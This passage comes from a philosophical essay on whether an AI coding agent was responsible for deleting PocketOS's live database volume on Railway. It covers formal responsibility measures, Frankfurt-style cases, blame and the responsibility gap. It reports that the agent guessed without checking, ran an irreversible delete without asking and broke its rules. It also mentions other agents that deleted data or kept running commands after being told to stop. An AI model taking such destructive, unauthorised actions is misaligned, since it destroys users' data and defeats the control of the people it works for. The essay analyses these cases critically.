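(increase in the chance of loss) + *α* × (increase in the chance of causing it)

where both increases compare the action with the safest alternative, the second counts as zero if it is negative, and *α* is a number that says how much causing matters. The degree is 0.2 + 0.2*α* when nothing else threatens the data, 0.2*α* when the agent knows that the data will be gone tonight anyway, and 0.08 in the last row. If *α* is more than 0.4, an agent that deletes doomed data is therefore more responsible than one that adds eight percentage points to a real risk. Many people would reject that, and nothing in the definition fixes *α*.

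A more serious problem is that all three definitions excuse an agent that is certain the volume is only for testing, however careless it was to be certain. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed without checking, which would be a reason to blame a person rather than excuse them. Beckers's definition in words says that the agent should have been able to foresee the outcome, but the formula uses only what the agent actually believed.

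One repair is to use the probability a careful engineer would have assigned after reading the same files. If that probability is 20%, the agent is responsible under all three definitions. This also avoids the need to find out what a language model believes, which is hard because its stated probabilities may not match its behaviour. But somebody then has to specify what a careful engineer is, just as Waymo had to specify an attentive driver.

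### When the data would have been lost anyway

The clean-up job that would have deleted the volume anyway resembles the cases Harry Frankfurt used in 1969 to argue against the principle of alternative possibilities. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, which suggests that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

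Suppose, similarly, that a saboteur has hidden a script in Cursor that monitors what the coding agent writes. If the agent starts to ask Crane a question, the script deletes the question and sends the delete command in the agent's name. As it happens, the agent sends the command on its own and the script does nothing. The agent could not have avoided deleting the volume, but anyone who held it responsible before hearing about the script has no reason to change their mind, because the script does not explain why the agent did what it did.

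The case is weaker if an ordinary clean-up job would have deleted the volume that night anyway. The loss is then unavoidable, but the agent is still free to ask, so the case counts only against the claim that responsibility for an outcome requires being able to prevent it. Beckers, like Fischer and Ravizza, treats the two kinds of case alike, but a defender of the principle could give up the claim about outcomes and keep the one about actions.

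Defenders have several replies to the stronger case. The simplest is that some alternative always remains. The agent could have *begun* a question, and then the script would have caused the deletion instead. Fischer calls such remnants "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to be what makes anyone responsible. For a language model, the flicker could be a single token, such as "Should" in place of the first token of the command. The saboteur could remove even that by giving the script the weights, the text so far and the random seed, which would let it compute the agent's next token before the agent produces it.

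But that improvement strengthens another reply, which Robert Kane and David Widerker developed. They ask how Black knows in time what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then the decision was already determined, and incompatibilists never agreed that a determined agent is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide otherwise after giving the sign. The coding agent is determined, since a script computes its next token from the seed. An incompatibilist will therefore say that the agent was not responsible with or without the script, so the example won't persuade her.

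Alfred Mele and David Robb answered in 1998 with a case that requires no prediction. A second process in a person's brain runs alongside his own thinking and will produce a decision at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision himself right then. He does make it himself, through a process that isn't determined. The equivalent for a database would be a job that sends the delete command at noon unless the coding agent sends it at noon. Critics doubt that one process could block the other at exactly the right moment without interfering earlier. Software does this routinely, since a program can give one command priority. The undetermined decision is harder to supply, because it would need a physical source of randomness in place of the seed.

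Those who explain abilities as dispositions reply instead that the script is like the styrofoam around a fragile glass. They say the agent keeps its general ability to ask and would show it in any environment without the script, so the principle survives if it requires only general ability. But Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair, keeps his general ability too, and nobody blames him. The cases differ because the ropes explain why Ben stayed where he was, while the script doesn't explain the deletion. Drawing that distinction requires looking at what actually led to the act, which is where Fischer and Ravizza located responsibility.

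In the case of the hidden script, the agent is responsible under all three formal definitions. Its command caused the loss by every test for causation, and because it didn't know about the script, it believed that asking would have been safer. The definitions keep part of the principle of alternative possibilities, but they require only that the agent *believed* it had a better option. Oddly, if an agent wrongly believed that asking would cause the loss just as surely as deleting, it would not be responsible under any of them, even though it could easily have saved the data.

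Beckers objects to how Braham and van Hees reach their verdict. Their variables stand for each party's strategy, and the script's strategy was to delete the volume if the agent didn't, so their test counts the script as a cause of the loss even though it played no part. Braham and van Hees accept that their test can't handle conditional strategies, and reply that the question is about the agent that acted. That is true of Frankfurt's question, but an investigator at PocketOS would want to know about both the agent and the script.

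### Is the agent to blame?

Beckers treats responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Whether to blame an agent also depends on how bad the outcome was, whether the action prevented something worse, and what a better action would have required. In the PocketOS case, the loss disrupted at least dozens of people's weekends, the deletion prevented nothing worse, and asking a question would have required a short wait.

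It doesn't follow that the agent deserves blame, because it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve it. A storm can be responsible for a power cut in the sense that it caused the cut, but no one would seriously blame the storm. Many people put AI agents in the same category. Keshet does so because a model has no thoughts that mean anything to it. List allows that some AI systems may have free will, but thinks responsibility also needs a capacity for moral thought. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says in Aquino's article that only human beings bear responsibility for what AI generates.

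Crane called the agent's list of the rules it had broken a confession, and it reads like one, but he could not rely on it the way people rely on confessions. When a person admits to breaking the rules, we expect her to remember it and behave differently next time. Writing the list did not change the agent's weights, and unless someone saved a note for the agent, its next session would begin with no trace of the deletion.

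Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued for the opposing view in 2004. They hold that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, can adapt its rules, and can do things that are morally good or bad. It is then accountable for what it does, and people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. On this view, retraining Claude or taking away Cursor's access to live systems would be a response to the agent's own wrongdoing.

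Experiments suggest that many people are ready to talk this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier work in which participants attributed similar blame and states of mind to a human, a group and a robot run by AI. But these attributions are poor evidence of the robot's actual states of mind.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. Floridi and Sanders separate being accountable from being fully responsible, and nobody disputes that a dangerous agent should be changed or switched off. But we also repair or replace a faulty brake without thinking it has done wrong. The agent would differ from the brake if it responded to the relevant reasons across many situations, and the reruns with a labelled volume would give some evidence about that. Keshet would still object that an agent could pass every such test and have nothing at stake in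 the result.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this worry in 2004 and named it the responsibility gap. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, a manufacturer can't foresee or control what an autonomous, unpredictable machine will do, so it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society then has to ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause. Users, developers and the firms that deploy AI agents all lack complete control over them.

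The usual reply is that people don't need complete control of a machine to be responsible for the risks they take with it. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't foresee which child it will bite. Several people could have prevented the loss at PocketOS:

- Railway's managers could have delayed the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, says that the company has since added the same delay for programs.
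- They could also have made it harder to create a token with such wide powers. Crane says that every token had them. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's design didn't make it obvious which one to pick.
- Crane could have kept the token off his computer and a recent backup somewhere else. He told a critic, in a reply that PC Gamer quotes, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."
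- Cursor's developers could have made the software block destructive commands until a human approved them, since a written rule depends on the model following it.
- Anthropic could have trained the model to ask more often, though this might have made it slower and more annoying to use.

The delay is the best supported of these. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had almost two days to spare.

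None of these people could have known that an agent would delete this volume on that Friday, but by then they had good reason to expect that some agent would delete something important. Fortune had reported on Replit's deletion nine months earlier. In December 2025, according to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent kept running commands even though its user had told it not to run anything. Matthias's argument depends on nobody being able to foresee the harm, and this kind of harm was already well known.

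The formal definitions apply to these people without the doubts about a machine's beliefs. Suppose Railway's managers thought that one customer in 1,000 would lose live data each year through a mistaken command, and that a delay would prevent nine in ten of these losses. Leaving out the delay then raises each customer's annual risk from 0.01% to 0.1%. It was also a cause of PocketOS's loss, so the managers are responsible on all three definitions. But on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which is the increase in the chance of loss, their degree of responsibility is only 0.0009, against 0.2 for the agent. If Railway had 100,000 such customers, the same decision would cause 90 more of them to lose data every year. Measuring responsibility one loss at a time therefore understates it for anyone who sets a rule for many people.

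*The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes a narrower point that still holds, that it is hard to blame any *one* individual. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In a 2009 draft of their paper, Braham and van Hees argued that people conclude too quickly from such cases that responsibility is missing. Under their definition, several people can be responsible for the same loss, and their shares of responsibility need not add up to 100%.

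*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, argues that in a system of many AI agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single endpoint. It adds that evidence of negligent policies could shift blame towards whoever ran the agents.

Ordinary people still seem to hold developers responsible when an AI causes harm. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged developers causally responsible even when the AI played the leading part. They judged a developer who had ignored safety tests for profit much the same as one who had never run any. Telling participants about the developer barely changed how they judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the human user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a survey in which respondents held both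 developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more.

Some gaps in responsibility may remain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that we usually hold the operator of a machine responsible, and that an autonomous agent may have no human operator. Somebody must still have released it, but that person may be impossible to find. And if everyone involved took reasonable care and an agent did something unforeseeable, nobody would be to blame, as with some accidents that involve no machines. The law can still make a company liable for the damage without proof of fault.

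People may also close the gap by blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame tends to fall on the human closest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over it. At PocketOS the closest human was Crane, and he did leave a powerful token on his computer. But he could have protected only his own company's data, while Railway's managers could have made such deletions reversible for every customer.
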